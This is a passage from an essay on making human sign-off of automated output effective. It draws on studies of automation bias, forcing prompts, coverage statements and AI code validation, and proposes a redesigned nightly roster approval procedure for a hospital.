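A *forcing prompt* makes people think before they can accept a machine's output, for instance by requiring them to give their own answer first or making them wait. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that such prompts reduced people's reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations of the advice did. People gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, so an employer who uses them can expect complaints. The experiment tested advice that people could follow or reject, not faults that the machine had failed to flag.

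*Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several additions to an AI adviser's screen. Reflective questions seemed to make people question the AI's reasoning, while visual explanations produced only a small, non-significant improvement in people's judgement of when to rely on it. A display of the AI's past performance may have led people to follow it more even when it was wrong, so a hospital should be wary of a screen showing that the last two hundred rosters passed.

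A reminder alone does little. In Skitka's experiment, half of the students saw the word "Verify" whenever the aid told them to do something, and it reduced neither kind of error. It could hardly have reduced omission errors, because it didn't appear when the aid missed an event and gave no instruction. Frequent requests for confirmation may even teach people not to read them. One developer interviewed for *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) had learned to answer an AI agent's requests with "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

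Extra time alone may not help either. Becker and colleagues cite experiments in which people kept missing rare targets even when the experimenters made them wait before answering or showed them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at. A timer on the approval button would probably have the same weakness.

The wording of the question matters more. Taylor and colleagues asked people which item *most resembled* the target, instead of whether the target was present. People then no longer missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. But when Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second question, whether that item really was a target, the problem returned. For a roster, the equivalent first question would be "Which ward worries you most tonight?" An experienced manager might name acute medicine every night and still approve the staffing. The manager needs to be asked for something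 that a dangerous roster would lack, such as the name of an experienced colleague who can help the newest nurse on that ward.

### Stating what the check did not cover

The pass message could read "Rest hours, nurse numbers and registration checked; experience and vacant posts not checked." This wording corrects the belief that a pass covers everything, and it takes up one line on the screen. Nobody appears to have tested whether signers who see it find more of the errors that the check doesn't cover.

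The closest research is on AI chatbots. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) examines attempts to teach people which kinds of question a language model gets wrong. One difficulty is matching the case at hand to a general description. A manager who reads "experience not checked" likewise has to work out that the warning applies tonight because of two particular nurses on one ward. The screen can do most of that matching by showing, under the warning, how long ago each nurse qualified.

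Coverage statements can also reveal assumptions. One developer told Felder and colleagues about an AI-written plan that was impossible because of a network restriction recorded deep in another team's wiki. Their system, WAYPOINT, lists a plan's assumptions and the tests the finished work must pass, so that developers can challenge each one. In a comparison with ordinary planning tools, 16 developers using WAYPOINT focused more of their comments on what the software should do and how to verify it. They felt more in control, but reviewing took longer. This suggests listing assumptions directs attention to the right matters, though the comparison didn't measure how many faults the developers caught.

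A list, like planted faults, can include only what somebody has already thought of. It is most useful for things that are hard to put into rules, such as whether tonight's patients are unusually sick. It could do harm if managers treated it as complete and stopped looking for anything else.

### Trying the rules on concrete cases

People find it hard to see what a rule permits, but they may recognise a bad result when they see one. The most developed recent work on this comes from programming. In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) first studied 394 bugs in code written by two AI models. About 82% of the bugs would be visible to someone reading a precise plain-language description of what the code does, and most of those were recognisable from one line and its neighbours. The largest group, 44% to 47% of the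 visible bugs, arose because the request left something open and the model filled the gap incorrectly. For example, a program might discard records that the user wanted to keep.

The system translates the code into structured English by mostly fixed rules, so the description doesn't depend on an AI's loose summary. An AI model then compares the description with the original request and highlights suspicious lines, each with a specific question for the user. The user can accept a suggested change, keep the line or explain what they meant. Once the user approves the description, a formal tool checks the code against properties derived from it. Across the models and tasks tested, between 28.7% and 73.2% of programs were correct before this process, and between 65.4% and 93.5% were correct afterwards.

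This is a large improvement on the kind of error that a formal check can't detect by itself. But it results from the whole process, including the AI's questions and the repairs. The highlighting also brings back the original problem, because a user who answers every question may assume that the lines without one are fine. Testing for this would require a trial of Yuan and colleagues' method that reports separately on faults the AI failed to highlight.

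A roster system can generate rosters that satisfy every rule and show them to managers, who say whether they would accept them. This doesn't rely on an AI to guess what is suspicious. It works better if the system searches for extreme cases, such as the least experienced pair the rules allow on each ward, than if it picks examples at random. In the earlier example, three such cases, one for each ward, would always include the dangerous roster, which puts the two new nurses together on acute medicine. Only six of the 90 ways to staff the three wards do this, so five different random examples would include at least one of them only 30% of the time, and ten would do so 52% of the time. The search can use only facts in the hospital's records, so somebody still has to think about risks that aren't recorded.

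### A new sign-off for the night roster

These remedies suggest a different procedure for the hospital, which it would run partly when it changes its rules and partly every evening.

Whenever the rules change, ward managers spend an hour reviewing extreme rosters that the new rules allow. They see the least experienced legal pair on each ward, the largest number of newcomers on one shift and some near misses from previous years, and say which they would refuse. For each refusal, the hospital writes a rule if it can. If it can't, it adds the problem to the list of things the check doesn't cover. The session is also failure training, because managers see that a roster can pass the check and still be dangerous.

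In the evening, the manager sees three possible rosters for the night, with each nurse's experience beside the name. All three satisfy the rules. The short list of matters the software doesn't check appears below them, filled in with tonight's facts, such as "night coordinator: post vacant". The manager marks each roster as acceptable or not. For each acceptable roster, the manager also names the experienced colleague the newest nurse on acute medicine can turn to. The software shows the result of the check only after the manager has done this.

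The manager should notice a difference in experience more easily when comparing rosters than when looking at only one, and can choose another roster if one is bad. If the solver picks three different rosters at random from the 90, there is a 19% chance that at least one puts the two new nurses together on acute medicine, but only about one chance in 6,000 that all three do. Comparing the rosters won't expose a fault that all three share, such as the missing coordinator, so the screen also lists the facts.

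About one roster in fifty is a seed, drawn from past incidents and varied so that managers don't learn to look for a single pattern. Whatever the manager decides, the software keeps the seed from reaching the ward. Straight afterwards, it tells the manager that the roster was a seed and has them decide again using the real alternatives. If each evening's set of three counted as one roster, a manager would see only about seven seeds a year. Ten managers would see about 73 between them, enough for the hospital to judge the procedure as a whole.

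The manager knows that each month the chief nurse will ask about a few decisions, chosen at random from both approvals and refusals. A refusal takes one click and needs no written report.

Each part of the new procedure has some evidence behind it, but nobody has tested the combination, and it takes longer than clicking "approve". A hospital could test it by introducing it on half of its wards and planting the same faults on all of them. If managers using the procedure don't catch more of the faults they haven't met in training, the extra time achieves very little.

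### Taking the signature away

The hospital might do better to drop the nightly signature and spend the time on the rules. Gaube and colleagues note that catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the person can identify them and whether the available interventions work. If one of these conditions isn't met and the hospital can't change that, reminders and planted faults won't make the sign-off effective.

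The earlier example can be used to compare time spent on sign-off with time spent on the rules. Of 900 rosters that pass, 20 have a residual error. Reviewing all 900 for five minutes each takes 75 hours. A relaxed signer who finds 30% of the errors stops six, provided every objection succeeds. If 75 hours of work on the rules would prevent more than six errors, the hospital is better off without the signature. The new rules would also protect the next 900 rosters, whereas the signer would need another 75 hours. If the redesigned sign-off raised detection to 60%, work on the rules would have to prevent more than 12 errors to beat it in the first round.

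Without signers, the hospital would lose the people who notice new kinds of fault, but it could keep some of that benefit by reviewing a sample of rosters properly. Spending 20 minutes on each of 45 rosters, out of the 900, would take 15 hours and leave 60 hours for the rules. A sample will miss most bad rosters, but it can reveal a pattern. The hospital should also stop telling patients and staff that a manager approves every roster.

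The case for removing the signature is strongest when the same specification governs many outputs and the facts behind it seldom change. Experts can review a mathematical theorem's statement and definitions once, and signing again each time the proof checker reruns adds little. A night roster, however, depends on who is ill and which posts are empty that evening, which nobody could have known when reviewing the rules. The hospital could therefore drop the signature on wards where any two qualified nurses can cope, and keep it on acute medicine.
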